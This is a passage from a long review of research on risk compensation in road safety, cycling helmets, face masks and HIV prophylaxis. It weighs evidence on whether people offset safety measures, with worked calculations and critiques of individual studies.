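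In an invented state where 700 car occupants, 150 pedestrians, 90 motorcyclists and 20 cyclists die in a normal year, an 8 percent fall in occupant deaths would save 56 people. The increases in the other groups would add deaths of about 13 pedestrians, 3 motorcyclists and 3 cyclists. The state would have 37 fewer deaths overall, having given back about a third of the saving. Based on their results, Evans and Graham rejected risk homeostasis, though they acknowledged some evidence of offsetting.

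Later American studies disagree about whether even this partial offset occurs. Calkins and Zlatoper compared states in 1988 and again in 1997, and found more deaths among people outside cars in states with belt laws. This comparison cannot rule out that states with dangerous roads passed belt laws sooner. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used records of actual belt use and allowed for the possibility that dangerous roads affect belt use. They found that belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the official estimate, and found no significant sign of compensation. *Risk compensation or risk reduction* (2007) reports that people outside cars also became safer.

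Belts saved fewer lives than officials expected. This could have happened even if drivers did not compensate, because the most dangerous drivers may be the last to buckle up. Suppose a belt cuts its wearer's risk of death by 45 percent, 40 percent of drivers already wear one, and a law persuades another 50 percent to start. If all drivers crash equally often, driver deaths fall by 27 percent. If the remaining 10 percent crash three times as often as everyone else, deaths fall by only 22 percent. Nobody has changed how they drive, but a researcher who ignored the difference in crash rates would report an f of about −0.2.

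When Leonard Evans allowed for this in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, actual reductions in deaths agreed closely with the calculated ones, and he put f for belt laws between −0.1 and 0.2. A value above zero would mean that buckling up makes drivers slightly more careful. His range describes people protected by belts, so it does not show what happened to pedestrians.

Researchers have also observed drivers directly. Jackson describes a study in Birmingham, England, by O'Neill and colleagues, who found that after the British law cars went faster on straight two-lane roads but slower round bends. Lund and Zador compared drivers in Newfoundland with drivers in Nova Scotia, which had no new law, and found no difference in speed, following distance or behavior at yellow lights. Jackson objects that Wilde's theory never specifies which behavior should change, and that the Newfoundland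 observations came only three to six weeks after the law. Both points are fair, but a large response would have had to go undetected on every measure Lund and Zador chose.

### When the road becomes more dangerous

Wilde's best-known case is the temporary drop in accidents when Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967. Evans notes that traffic deaths also dropped in Iceland when it made the same switch, so the Swedish result was probably not a fluke.

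The early drop is good evidence that people who fear a danger can become more cautious than it warrants. The return to normal is much weaker evidence that people aim for a target level of risk. Once Swedes were used to driving on the right, their roads were about as dangerous as before, so accident rates would have returned to roughly their old level whether or not drivers had such a target. Testing for full offset requires a lasting change in how dangerous the roads are, which the switch did not produce. The national figures also cannot separate the effect of drivers' own caution from that of anything the authorities did to manage the change.

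Elvik (2022), in *Which is the more important for road safety*, examines a lasting danger, sharp bends. They have high accident rates, yet roads with many of them are hardly more dangerous than straighter roads, probably because drivers adapt. From detailed studies of individual bends, Elvik estimates f at about −0.7, so the added risk is about 30 percent of what it would be if drivers did not adapt. Drivers on winding roads also go more slowly on the straight stretches between bends.

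That figure measures how drivers respond to a hazard, so they wouldn't necessarily give back 70 percent of the gain if the road authority straightened the bend. They might give back more, because people tend to drive faster on straight roads, or less, because habits persist. But the estimate does show how strongly people respond to a danger they can see coming and can deal with by easing off the accelerator.

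An older experiment found a similar figure for a change in the car. Evans and Herman asked drivers to pull out across the path of an approaching car, with either normal or restricted acceleration. Normal acceleration gave them an extra 0.50 seconds to get clear, but they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, using up 74 percent of the added margin. The experiment had only seven drivers, though, and took place on a private road with the approaching car at constant speed.

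### Tests on individuals

Unlike casualty figures, experiments can hold everything constant except the thing under test. Jackson, supervised by Roger Blackman, used a driving simulator to test Wilde's claim that accidents respond to people's motives but not to restrictions on particular behavior. In the study, 24 students each drove four ten-minute sessions. An accident cost them either 50 cents or $2, and the speed limit was either 40 or 60 km/h. To give them a reason to take risks, Jackson promised 5 cents for every second by which they beat the average time.

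Accidents fell by about half when each one cost $2. Changing the speed limit changed how fast people drove but did not significantly change the number of accidents. Wilde's theory predicts both results. Accidents may not have risen significantly under the higher limit partly because drivers took corners no faster and made slightly more steering corrections.

Still, this is weak evidence for full offset. With 24 drivers, a moderate effect of the speed limit could easily have gone unnoticed. Besides collisions, accidents included running a red light and crossing the center line three times, which may depend less on speed than real crashes do. The drivers also couldn't get hurt. In the sessions with the higher penalty, each accident lost the students four times as much money but accidents only halved, so they lost about twice as much overall. Under a strict reading of the theory, they would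 have lost the same amount. Jackson replies that a crash may also have hurt their pride, in which case the total penalty rose less than fourfold.

In *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues (2023) separated two questions that earlier work on masks had mixed up: whether people offset some of a mask's protection by standing closer, and whether they do so because they feel less at risk. On the streets of Paris in 2021, experimenters with and without masks approached more than 4,500 pedestrians, stopped one meter away and asked for directions, leaving the pedestrians free to move. When the experimenter wore a mask, pedestrians stood 1 to 4 cm closer and were 24 to 29 percentage points more likely to rate the risk of infection as low.

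In a virtual-reality version, 64 people walked up to a computer-generated character who might carry a disease. They stopped 12 to 18 percent closer when the character wore a mask. People came closer the more the mask lowered their estimate of the risk, and those whose estimate did not change showed no clear change in distance.

Aranguren and colleagues take this as support for "risk homeostasis", by which they mean that people act on the risk they perceive. Wilde makes the stronger claim that people adjust their behavior until perceived risk returns to its target, and the laboratory results count against that. Participants rated the risk at the distances they had chosen, and although they had moved closer to the masked character, they still thought infection 36 to 51 percent less likely. If they had been restoring a fixed level of risk, they would have moved closer still. Politeness may have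 stopped them, since few people want to stand very close to a stranger, but in that case perceived risk was only one of the things that determined the distance.

Aranguren and colleagues put their results into a model of infection to test whether the lost distance could cancel the mask's protection. They chose values that made this more likely: a mask that only halves the risk, a person who already stands unusually close, and a further 15 cm of distance lost because of the mask. Even then, the lost distance canceled only part of the protection. That conclusion depends on an assumed curve for how infection risk falls with distance, which nobody has measured well.

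Averages can also hide who responds. *Risk Compensation* reports a trial that promoted helmets among 587 cyclists. Men with helmets rode at 19.2 km/h and men without at 16.8 km/h, while women's speeds were almost the same either way. The difference among men was probably too small to cancel a helmet's protection, and some of it may have arisen because faster riders were more willing to wear helmets.

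### Recent crash figures

Newer cars can brake for obstacles and steer back into their lane by themselves, so their crash records can help test whether safety gains survive changes in driver behavior. A large American study reported in 2025 by MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, found that cars with automatic emergency braking and lane keeping had significantly fewer injury crashes of the kinds those systems are meant to prevent. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) reports that among Mazdas built from 2015 to 2023, crash reductions were larger in cars that combined more features.

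These are net results, after any adaptation. They make full offset unlikely for these systems, if the drivers with and without them were otherwise similar. We can't tell from them how much larger the reduction would have been without adaptation, because nobody knows the engineering effect. Not all systems show gains, either. The Autopian quotes a study that linked adaptive cruise control to an 8 percent higher crash rate and ordinary cruise control to a 12 percent higher one, and suggests that drivers stop paying attention when the car does most of the driving. But cruise control is mainly a comfort feature, and people use it on particular roads and trips, so the association alone does not prove that explanation.

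Norway's long record doesn't clearly support either side. *Risk of road traffic injury in Norway 1970–2022* (Elvik, 2024) reports that the risk of injury fell over the half century. This is probably because protection in crashes and medical care improved, but also because official statistics miss more injuries than they used to. Insurance data, which start in 1992, show no fall in the risk of an accident that leads to a claim. Any increase in crashes was apparently too small to cancel the better protection. But cars and roads also became better at preventing crashes over those years, and the claims show no benefit from that. Drivers may have changed their behavior enough to cancel that benefit, or people may now claim for smaller dents.

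### Full offset against partial offset

None of these studies measures what Wilde's theory is about, the total accident loss of a whole population per hour of exposure. They measure deaths per mile, pedestrian deaths in one country and the distance between two people in Paris. Wilde's defenders can dismiss unfavorable results such as the belt studies on these grounds, but then they can't rely on favorable ones such as Peltzman's forecast, which used deaths per mile.

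Full offset remains possible for particular measures, and antilock brakes may have come close to it. There is little evidence that it happens in general beyond an unstable forecast, a temporary scare in Sweden and a small simulator study. Partial offset has better but uneven support. The mask experiments show the response directly, but rely on assumptions about how much protection is lost as a result. The belt studies are based on real deaths, but their findings conflict on whether drivers responded at all.

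The OECD group's "generally" also covers a wide range. Drivers seem to give back almost none of the protection a seat belt gives them, but they remove about 70 percent of the added danger of a sharp bend. An average of such figures would not help much in predicting the response to a new measure. Knowing why drivers respond differently to seat belts and bends would help more.

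## Which conditions for adaptation have researchers proposed?

Drivers respond very differently to seat belts and sharp bends, possibly because they feel a bend through the steering wheel and can deal with it by slowing down, whereas a belt hardly changes an ordinary trip. The OECD expert group (1990), James Hedlund (2000) and Rune Elvik (2004) each turned differences like these into a list of conditions under which people are likely to adapt.

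### The OECD group's five criteria

The group derived its criteria mainly from experience with vehicles. Pfafferott, who sets them out, was also preparing a study of old, slippery roads in East Germany that were about to be resurfaced for better grip. That case can illustrate all five criteria.

Interaction with the measure means that drivers perceive its effect, or have at least heard of it, and can influence what happens. On the new surface, they feel the tires hold and choose their own speed. Immediate feedback makes adaptation particularly likely. A driver who takes a wet bend a little faster finds out within seconds that the car stays on the road. Greater freedom of action means that the measure allows speeds or situations that were not possible before. Increased subjective safety is drivers' belief that they can now cope better in a critical moment. Extra motives are aims beyond getting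 somewhere, such as thrill. A winding road with good grip is more fun to drive fast, and the more easily drivers can use an improvement to drive this way, the more of the safety gain is at risk.

Pfafferott treats only interaction as a requirement. The other four conditions make a harmful response more likely, but Pfafferott does not indicate how many are needed or how they combine.

Pfafferott expected drivers to notice the better grip and change how they drove, which would reduce the benefit without eliminating it. The study was to measure speeds on treated and untreated roads, before and after the work, and to ask drivers for their reasons. This is a good design for finding out whether people adapt, but the speeds alone could not show which of the five criteria mattered, because all five lead to the same prediction for a road with better grip.

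### Hedlund's four conditions

Hedlund attached a rule of thumb to each of his conditions. The rule for visibility is that people will not compensate for a measure they don't know is there. They are especially likely to adapt if they know about the measure and also get direct feedback from it, as they do from brakes and studded tires.

The effect condition is that people will not compensate for something that doesn't affect them. Vrolix distinguishes several kinds of effect. A measure can make driving easier, as better brakes do. It can also change a driver's attitude, or make some people feel safer and leave others feeling the same. Some accounts call this condition "perceived benefit", which is narrower than Hedlund's term "effect", because a hot, uncomfortable helmet affects a motorcyclist without any benefit that the rider can feel.

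According to the rule for motivation, people will not compensate if they have no reason to change what they do. On the road, the usual reason is to save time. *Risk and safety in the transport sector*, Røsjø's summary of research reviews for the Research Council of Norway, reports that civil aviation and the railways offer few incentives to trade safety for speed. But people there may still compensate to save effort. Torkel Bjørnskau, one of the researchers Røsjø quotes, thinks that staff in train and air traffic control rooms offset some of the added safety by paying less attention.

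The last rule is that people will not compensate if rules or machinery tightly control their behavior. Drivers have a lot of freedom because the police do not enforce most traffic laws rigorously. Hedlund observed that some ice hockey and American football players responded to protective gear by playing more violently within the rules. In some cases the rules then became stricter.

### Why one low score is enough

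Hedlund combined the four conditions into a "compensation index". Under his rules, people will not compensate if any one of the conditions is missing, so a low score on any of them should prevent adaptation or at least reduce it. He therefore advises choosing measures that score low on at least one condition.

Suppose a railway fits its trains with better brakes and scores each condition from 0 to 10. The drivers know about the brakes (9), feel the difference (9) and often run late (9), but an automatic system sets the train's speed, so control scores 0. A high control score means people are free to change what they do. Under Hedlund's rules, the zero alone means that the drivers will not go faster, even though the average is 6.75.

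But the zero applies only to speed. The same drivers could watch the track less closely, and the automatic system doesn't stop them. The index therefore works best for one behavior at a time, and anyone who scores a safety measure as a whole may miss a behavior that people can still change.

Hedlund's index is an aid to judgment rather than a model fitted to data. Two people can score the same measure differently, and no calculation can show which of them is right.

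Under these rules, adaptation is unlikely if a condition is missing, but people won't necessarily adapt when all four are present. In *Hypotheses on risk compensation*, Bjørnskau similarly considers motives necessary but not sufficient, because drivers also need some possibility of compensating.

### Elvik's six factors

Elvik thought that the theories of risk homeostasis and risk compensation were too vague about mechanisms to test, and he wanted more specific hypotheses. He adapted six factors from Norwegian work by Bjørnskau and Amundsen, who published a survey of research, *Perceived risk and risk compensation in the transport system*, in 2003. As Vrolix lists them, adaptation is more likely when:

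1. people notice the measure easily;
2. they had already adapted to the hazard that the measure reduces;
3. the engineering effect is large;
4. the measure mainly prevents accidents, as antilock brakes are meant to, and doesn't just make injuries less severe, as airbags do;
5. an accident would do little material damage, which depends largely on the size of the vehicle;
6. people gain something by changing their behavior.

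The most useful addition is earlier adaptation, which is the caution people already take because of a danger. Drivers slow down or pay more attention on a narrow road, so they can drop that caution when the authorities widen it. This may also explain the contrast between bends and seat belts. Drivers already slow down a lot for bends. If few people drove slowly because they weren't wearing a seat belt, they had little caution to drop when a law made them wear one. Philip Trammell's model of an AI lab also led to the expectation that people compensate most where fear had been holding them back.

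The seat belt results also fit the distinction between accidents and injuries. Bjørnskau's explanation, as Røsjø summarizes it, is that nobody wants to crash, even in a car with airbags. Drivers can also feel the effect of better brakes on every trip, but they normally get no feedback from an airbag until they crash.

The size of the engineering effect predicts adaptation less reliably, because people respond to the improvement they believe in. Norway made an ice-driving course compulsory for new drivers at the end of the 1970s. Some years later, Alf Glad found that young men who had taken the course were more likely to have accidents on icy roads than young men who had not. Bjørnskau thinks they probably drove faster, because such training can increase people's confidence more than their skill. If the course taught them little, its engineering effect was small, so Elvik's factor would predict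 little adaptation, while the OECD group's criterion of subjective safety would predict a lot. The accidents fit the OECD criterion better, although Røsjø gives no figures for how fast the men drove.

The three lists line up roughly as follows.

| What matters | OECD group | Hedlund | Elvik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the measure | Interaction with the measure; immediate feedback | Visibility | Easy to notice |
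| What the measure changes | Greater freedom of action; increased subjective safety | Effect | Large engineering effect; prevents accidents, not just injuries |
| Reasons to change behavior | Extra motives | Motivation | Something to gain; little material damage at stake |
| Being able to change behavior | Interaction with the measure | Control | None |
| Earlier behavior | None | None | Already adapted to the hazard |

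The OECD group's freedom of action is easy to confuse with Hedlund's control, but the group meant what the measure itself makes possible, such as a higher speed in bends, while Hedlund meant what rules and machinery allow. New tires give a van driver more grip, but a speed limiter prevents the driver from using it to go faster on the motorway. Only Hedlund lists outside control as a separate condition, which makes his list the most useful for workplaces where somebody supervises the work. Elvik doesn't list feeling safe, though it might underlie several of his factors.

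None of the lists accounts for problems that arise when people respond differently from one another. Røsjø describes how Israel and Austria introduced flashing green lights to warn drivers that amber was coming. Some drivers prepared to stop, as the planners had intended, but many accelerated to get through, and rear-end collisions rose sharply. The danger came from the mix of these responses, which a single score for "the driver" would not have captured.

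### Scoring the bicycle helmet

In 2001 John Adams, who opposed Britain's seat belt law, and Mayer Hillman used Hedlund's index in a dispute about bicycle helmets. Their opponents, Thompson, Thompson and Rivara, had reviewed five case-control studies and concluded that helmets protect the head in a crash and that cyclists should wear them. Adams and Hillman accepted that helmets help in a crash, but expected cyclists to ride less carefully when wearing them.

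They rated helmets high on all four conditions. Cyclists obviously know that they are wearing a helmet. On the effect condition, they repeated Hedlund's question of whether a cyclist feels safer in a helmet, and considered compensation likely if so. They gave no figures on how many cyclists would say yes. On motivation, they argued that only cyclists whose riding was unaffected by concern for safety would be unlikely to respond. They also said that cycling leaves people at least as free as driving does.

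The ratings for visibility and control are hard to dispute, but the one for motivation misapplies the condition. Concern for safety explains why a cyclist without a helmet rides carefully, but Hedlund's condition requires a reason to ride differently, such as a faster trip, and on a flat road a cyclist has to pedal harder to go faster. Elvik's factors would have given a mixed result. A helmet reduces injuries rather than accidents, which makes adaptation less likely, but a bicycle crash does little material damage, which makes adaptation more likely.

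Thompson, Thompson and Rivara quoted Hedlund's view that compensation does not cancel the benefit of every safety law. Adams and Hillman quoted him too, and answered that compensation does cancel the benefit of some.

Thompson, Thompson and Rivara also argued that cyclists would have to take four times as much risk to cancel a helmet's protection, which they thought unlikely. That figure leaves out injuries to the rest of the body. Suppose half the expected harm in a bicycle crash is to the head, and a helmet prevents three-quarters of it. Each crash then does 62.5 percent as much harm as it would without a helmet, so cyclists would cancel the benefit by crashing 1.6 times as often.

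Thompson, Thompson and Rivara wanted a systematic review, in which researchers decide which studies to include before they look at the evidence. They said they would accept the result if it went against them. Adams and Hillman doubted that such a review was possible. They cited Hedlund, who had reported a search on nine ways of preventing road injuries that found 54,078 titles and abstracts, most of which he thought did not meet minimal scientific standards. Adams and Hillman also pointed out that Britain had one cycling death for every 25 million km cycled. One extra fatal mistake in many millions of kilometers could offset a helmet's benefit, and a researcher watching cyclists would probably never see it.

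### What the later review found

Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues (2018) describe *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* as the first systematic review of whether cyclists take more risks when they wear helmets. They screened 145 articles and kept 23 studies. By their count, 18 did not support risk compensation, three were mixed and two supported it. In ten of the studies, cyclists with helmets behaved more safely than those without.

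This count is less decisive than it looks because sixteen of the studies used surveys or crash records, and most of those compared people who wear helmets with people who don't. In a German study, for example, injured cyclists without helmets were more than twice as likely to be drunk as those with helmets. Cautious people may choose both to wear a helmet and to stay sober, so the comparison can't show how the same people would ride without a helmet. One of the surveys related helmet use to drinking, smoking, skipping school and bullying, rather than to risks taken on a bicycle.

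The two supportive studies came from one British laboratory, and neither measured how cyclists ride. In one, a researcher cycled with and without a helmet and found that motorists passed him more closely when he wore it. The other, *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016), fitted people with an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. The helmet wearers took more risk in a task that involved inflating a balloon on a computer screen, although a helmet could not have protected them. Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet unconsciously brought safety to mind.

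Only three studies, all Norwegian, observed the same cyclists with and without a helmet. In the first, 35 people rode 400 meters downhill in Oslo. Regular helmet wearers rode more slowly and felt less safe without their helmet, while the others showed no difference. An experiment with 27 cyclists, published in 2013, found the same pattern in speed. The third study, published in 2018, randomized the order in which people rode with and without a helmet. Those who did not usually wear a helmet rode no more slowly without one, even after they had time to get used to wearing one.

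The researchers who ran the first two experiments thought their results supported risk compensation. Esmaeilikia and colleagues counted neither as support, reasoning that slowing down when a helmet comes off is not the same as speeding up when one goes on. This reading is sensible for a helmet law, because the law affects people who don't already wear helmets, and those people did not change their behavior in the experiments.

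It is too strict to explain the regular wearers, whose speed did depend on the helmet. They may have come to ride faster over years of wearing one. Or they may have slowed down without it because they felt uneasy riding without something they were used to. The experiments can't show which explanation is right.

Later work has not settled the question. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, a review of meta-analyses, concludes that the fall in deaths and serious injuries probably outweighs any adaptation, but that it is unclear whether behavioral effects help or harm. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* cites a newer study in which cyclists who said they always wore a helmet got into risky situations more often than those who said they didn't wear one. This study again compares different people, rather than the same people with and without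 a helmet. On this evidence, a large response to helmets looks unlikely, but a small one is possible.

### What a failed prediction means for the index

Adams and Hillman thought it "highly probable" that helmeted cyclists would take more risk, but the Norwegian experiments show no such change in people new to helmets. This counts against using high scores on all four conditions to predict that people will adapt. It doesn't refute Hedlund's rules, which only cover what happens when a condition is missing.

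One could make the forecast fit the result by revising one of the scores. In the first Oslo experiment, the riders who felt less safe without a helmet slowed down, and those who felt no different did not. This is expected if effect is a real condition, and it suggests that Adams and Hillman rated effect too high for people who don't normally wear helmets. But if people can revise a score after they learn the outcome, as here, the index will fit any finding. Elvik made the same complaint about risk homeostasis.

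To refute a rule, researchers would have to find people adapting to a measure that clearly scores low on one condition. Gamble and Walker's experiment comes closest. Participants could feel the helmet but thought of it as part of an eye tracker, so it was barely visible to them as a safety measure, and they still took more risk. One balloon task is not enough to cast serious doubt on Hedlund's first rule, but the same finding from other laboratories with real hazards would be.

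In a fairer test of the whole index, people who don't know the outcomes would score a few dozen safety measures, and researchers would compare the scores with the feedback parameter observed for each measure. Little data is available for this at present. Elvik (2015) notes that evaluations of road safety measures rarely start from well-founded theoretical predictions, and without an estimate of the engineering effect nobody can calculate the feedback parameter.

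## Do people have to notice a measure and feel its effect?

Until someone tests Hedlund's whole index, the best evidence on each condition comes from studies that vary that condition and hold the others constant. For visibility, researchers can compare people who know about a safety measure with people who don't. For effect, they can compare measures that people feel, such as better brakes, with measures they don't, such as airbags.

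### Protection that nobody announced

Hedlund's first rule is that people won't compensate for a measure they don't know is there. The Dutch researcher W. R. Janssen tested this almost directly in two laboratory experiments in the late 1980s. *Beslissingsprocessen van verkeersdeelnemers* (Levelt, 1992) reviews both experiments and a later trial on the road.

Participants sat at a computer and chose a driving speed "for the coming month" a hundred times in a row. They began each month with a fixed wage and lost money for every hour on the road, so driving faster saved money, but it also made an accident more likely and more expensive. After each choice, the screen showed whether they had had an accident and how much of the wage was left. They kept 1 percent of their earnings at the end.

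Janssen then halved the chance of an accident at every speed, told one group but not another, and let both continue for a hundred more months. The informed participants sped up almost immediately, until their expected accident loss per hour was back at its old level. The uninformed participants' loss was at first 40 percent lower than before, but only 20 percent lower by the end. In the second experiment, another uninformed group continued for two hundred months, and the reduction disappeared. On Evans's scale, with an engineering effect of 50 percent, f was about −1 for the informed participants almost from the start. For the uninformed participants, it went from −0.2 to −0.6 in the first experiment and reached −1 in the second.

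People compensated for a measure that nobody had told them about because they could see that accidents had become rarer. Being told about the measure made people respond sooner, but it did not make their final response larger. This result contradicts Hedlund's first rule, if the rule is taken literally.

Levelt questions whether this proves that people can detect changes in very small risks. Each choice stood for a month of driving, so accidents appeared on the screen fairly often. Real drivers go much longer between accidents. Suppose a driver has one crash in ten years on average, and a hidden improvement to the car halves that rate. The chance of going five years without a crash rises from 61 to 78 percent. A driver who has just gone five years without a crash can't tell from that whether the car has improved.

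The rule may therefore hold for measures that people don't know about and that make a difference only in rare accidents. But even for these measures, the evidence is mostly indirect. For example, Evans applied the rule without testing it when he put f at about zero for the beams inside car doors, reasoning that most drivers are unaware of them.

The full return to the old level also looks like support for risk homeostasis. Levelt points out, however, that participants who only wanted to keep as much money as possible would have sped up by a similar amount. The two predictions can even coincide exactly. Suppose an hour on the road costs a, and the expected accident loss per kilometer at speed v is cvⁿ. The total cost per kilometer is

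a/v + cvⁿ

and it is lowest when cvⁿ⁺¹ = a/n. The left side of that equation is the expected accident loss per hour, and the right side doesn't contain c. Halving c therefore leaves the loss per hour unchanged, although these participants have no target risk and are only adding up money. Their loss per kilometer still falls, because they cover more ground in each hour.

### Seat belts on a go-kart and on the motorway

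People may respond more to a change in their protection than to its level. Someone who has always worn a seat belt knows it is there but has experienced no change.

Streff and Geller tested this in *An Experimental Test of Risk Compensation* (1988). They had people drive a five-horsepower go-kart round an oval track in two sets of 15 trials. Some started with a belt and others without, and half of the participants switched after the first set. The researchers timed each lap, recorded how far the drivers strayed from their lane and asked how safe they felt. Streff writes in *Driving Safety and Safety Engineering* that this was the first experiment to allow controlled comparisons both between people and within the same people.

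The comparison between belted and unbelted drivers did not support risk compensation. But people who started without a belt drove significantly faster once they put one on. Practice alone could make anyone faster in the second set, so the participants who did not switch are an important control.

In ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless*, an article for workplace-safety managers, Geller argues that risk compensation can be tested only by comparing the same people under different conditions, because it is supposed to happen when people perceive an increase in safety. If this is right, a measure counts as visible only when people notice a difference, and people who have known only the safer condition may not respond to it.

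Another possible explanation is that the belted drivers in Streff and Geller's first comparison were also compensating, but by too little for that comparison to detect. Suppose drivers' average lap times typically vary by 2 seconds from person to person, and a belt makes each driver half a second faster. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.6 seconds between two groups of 20, so the belt's effect could easily go unnoticed. Comparing each driver's laps with and without the belt removes those differences between people.

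Not every experiment finds that drivers behave differently when they start or stop wearing a seat belt. Evans's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* mentions a test-track study in which neither change systematically affected drivers' speed.

Janssen's road trial followed people for longer. He recruited habitual belt wearers and non-wearers to drive just over 100 km of motorway and then do two tasks on a closed road, changing lanes as quickly as possible and braking as late as possible before an obstacle. The non-wearers did everything twice, once with a belt and once without. Janssen had wanted the wearers to do the same, but most refused to drive without a belt.

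The immediate effect was small. The non-wearers' typical speed averaged 112.3 km/h with the belt and 111.1 km/h without it. They shifted significantly toward riskier driving on ten of the 39 measures Janssen recorded. The habitual wearers averaged 109.4 km/h and differed from the non-wearers on 21 of the measures, so driving differed more between the two groups than it did when non-wearers put on a belt.

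Some of the non-wearers then promised to start wearing a belt, and all came back three times over the following year. Compared with those who still drove without one, the new wearers drove faster, followed other cars more closely, changed lanes at higher speed and stopped nearer the obstacle. The share of their following gaps shorter than half a second rose from 5.5 to 13.4 percent, while in the comparison group it rose only to 6.7 percent. The difference in speed had disappeared by the last visit.

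This trial is the best direct evidence that seat belts can change how people drive. It partly answers Lund and Zador, who found no response in Newfoundland but observed drivers only weeks after the law took effect. But the groups were small, and Levelt agrees with Janssen that nobody can calculate a change in accident risk from the results. The results also concern people who had chosen not to wear a belt. Habitual wearers kept their belts on, so the trial cannot show whether they would have slowed down without them, as regular helmet wearers in Norway did without their helmets.

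### Drugs that prevent HIV

Researchers can hide whether a pill contains a drug, which they can't easily do with a seat belt. People without HIV take pre-exposure prophylaxis, or PrEP, to avoid catching the virus. In a blinded trial, they don't know whether they are taking PrEP or a placebo. Both groups have the same reason to feel protected, so if the trial is large enough, a difference in infections between them comes from the drug rather than from behavior. This difference is close to what Evans calls the engineering effect. In an open-label study, participants know they are taking the drug, so the result also includes any change in behavior caused by that knowledge.

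If visibility matters, people should take more sexual risks in open-label studies than in blinded ones. A better test would compare people who believe the drug protects them with people who believe it doesn't. *Give PrEP a chance* (Rojas Castro, Delabre and Molina, 2019) explains that ethical objections rule out this comparison.

A meta-analysis of condom use and numbers of partners found no evidence of risk compensation. This was also true of open-label extensions, in which people from earlier trials knowingly continue with the drug. But the participants had received counseling about their behavior, and people who volunteer for a trial and stay on afterward may be unusually careful.

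A second review, of open-label studies and demonstration projects, found signs that people had sex without condoms with more partners and used condoms less overall. These changes may have been limited to men who have sex with men and who already reported such behavior. The review could combine results across studies only for diagnoses of other sexually transmitted infections. Those diagnoses are a poor measure of behavior because people on PrEP get tested more often and at more places on the body.

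Interviews give a more varied picture. In PROUD, a British PrEP study, about half of 41 participants said they had begun to take more risks, and all 41 had sometimes gone without condoms before. In the open-label extension of another trial, iPrEx, people said they felt safe instead of constantly worried. Some had planned to use PrEP so they could stop using condoms, but kept using them. Rojas Castro and colleagues conclude that the changes were more emotional than behavioral.

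None of this contradicts Hedlund's rule, but it suggests that knowing about a measure isn't enough to make people change their behavior. Rojas Castro and colleagues go further and want HIV researchers to drop the idea of risk compensation, partly because no such response has undermined the benefit of a prevention method. That is a good argument against withholding PrEP, but it doesn't show that people don't respond. They could use condoms less without cancelling PrEP's benefit, and they would then be more exposed to other infections, which PrEP doesn't prevent.

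Rojas Castro and colleagues also discuss Holt and Murphy's suggestion that people who don't take PrEP may become more relaxed about HIV because others take it. Such people would know about the measure without being directly protected by it. They might still be safer than before, since fewer people around them would carry a transmissible infection, but that depends on how many others use PrEP consistently.

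### A helmet presented as an eye tracker

Uninformed participants in Janssen's laboratory could still learn from accidents. Gamble and Walker used a helmet that could not affect the outcome, so their experiment is the strongest challenge to the visibility condition.

The researchers told 80 people that an eye tracker would record where they looked during some computer tasks. They randomly assigned 39 people to wear the tracker on a bicycle helmet and 41 to wear it on a baseball cap. The tracker did not work, but the experimenter ran a fake calibration to make it convincing. Each button press inflated a balloon on the screen and earned some imaginary money. The balloon would burst at a random point between 1 and 128 presses, and participants lost the money for that balloon unless they had stopped in time.

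Over 30 balloons, the helmet wearers averaged 40.4 presses on each balloon that did not burst, compared with 31.1 for the cap wearers. They also scored higher on a sensation-seeking questionnaire (23.2 compared with 18.8). Their anxiety did not change, so the helmet apparently did not increase their risk-taking by calming them. How often they cycled or wore a helmet made no difference.

If the helmet unconsciously brought safety to mind, as Gamble and Walker suggest, protective equipment could make people bolder about dangers it does not reduce. They present this as speculation that needs testing in real settings.

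The Bicycle Helmet Safety Institute's *Study blames bicycle helmets for risk compensation* (2016) objects that the helmet wearers had nothing to feel safer from, since a balloon on a screen can't hurt anyone. The institute promotes helmets, so it has a reason to dislike the result, and Gamble and Walker deliberately chose a task in which the helmet was useless. But the objection does identify a real limit, because the experiment is evidence of a general shift in mood rather than of compensation for protection.

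It is also uncertain whether the participants were unaware of the safety measure. They knew they were wearing a bicycle helmet, and people generally know what bicycle helmets are for. Gamble and Walker state that participants were not aware of wearing a safety device, but they don't describe asking participants about this. So Hedlund could reply that the helmet was visible, even if nobody mentioned its purpose.

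The two groups may also have differed from the start. Gamble and Walker measured anxiety before putting the equipment on, but not sensation seeking or risk taking. Random assignment makes a large difference unlikely, but with about 40 people in each group it doesn't rule one out. If more thrill-seekers got helmets, both scores would have been higher in that group, so the second result adds less support than it seems to.

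Taking more risk was also the better strategy here. If a balloon is equally likely to burst at any press up to 128, someone who always stops after p presses keeps on average p × (1 − p/128) presses' worth of money. This amount is highest at 64 presses. It is about 27.7 at the helmet wearers' 40.4 presses and about 23.5 at the other group's 31.1, so the helmet wearers could expect to earn roughly 18 percent more. Riding faster downhill has no such guaranteed benefit. Gamble and Walker think the physical task may be one reason the Norwegian cyclists who were new to helmets did not speed up. Those cyclists also rode both with and without a helmet, so they knew what the researchers were varying.

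A convincing replication would use several hundred people, measure their risk taking before and after, and then ask what they had thought about the helmet. For now, the visibility condition needs to change only to account for Janssen's hidden safety measure. People don't need to know about a measure if they can notice what it does.

### Antilock brakes and airbags

Antilock brakes, or ABS, keep the wheels turning under hard braking so that the driver can still steer, and they usually shorten the stopping distance. Evans cites a 1986 analysis by Langwieder of accidents among German cars without ABS, which predicted that fitting ABS to every car could reduce severe crashes by 10 to 15 percent. ABS also did well in early track tests, but *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that drivers in those tests approached at a set speed and then braked. Nobody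 was free to drive faster, so the tests measured only the engineering effect.

*Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes an experiment in Munich that measured the effect of ABS on accidents. Researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without ABS and collected accident data from 1981 to 1983. Based on risk homeostasis theory, they expected that ABS would not reduce accidents in the long run. In 1985 and 1986, they also studied how the drivers accelerated and behaved and what they thought of the brakes. They identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating the brakes in certain conditions.

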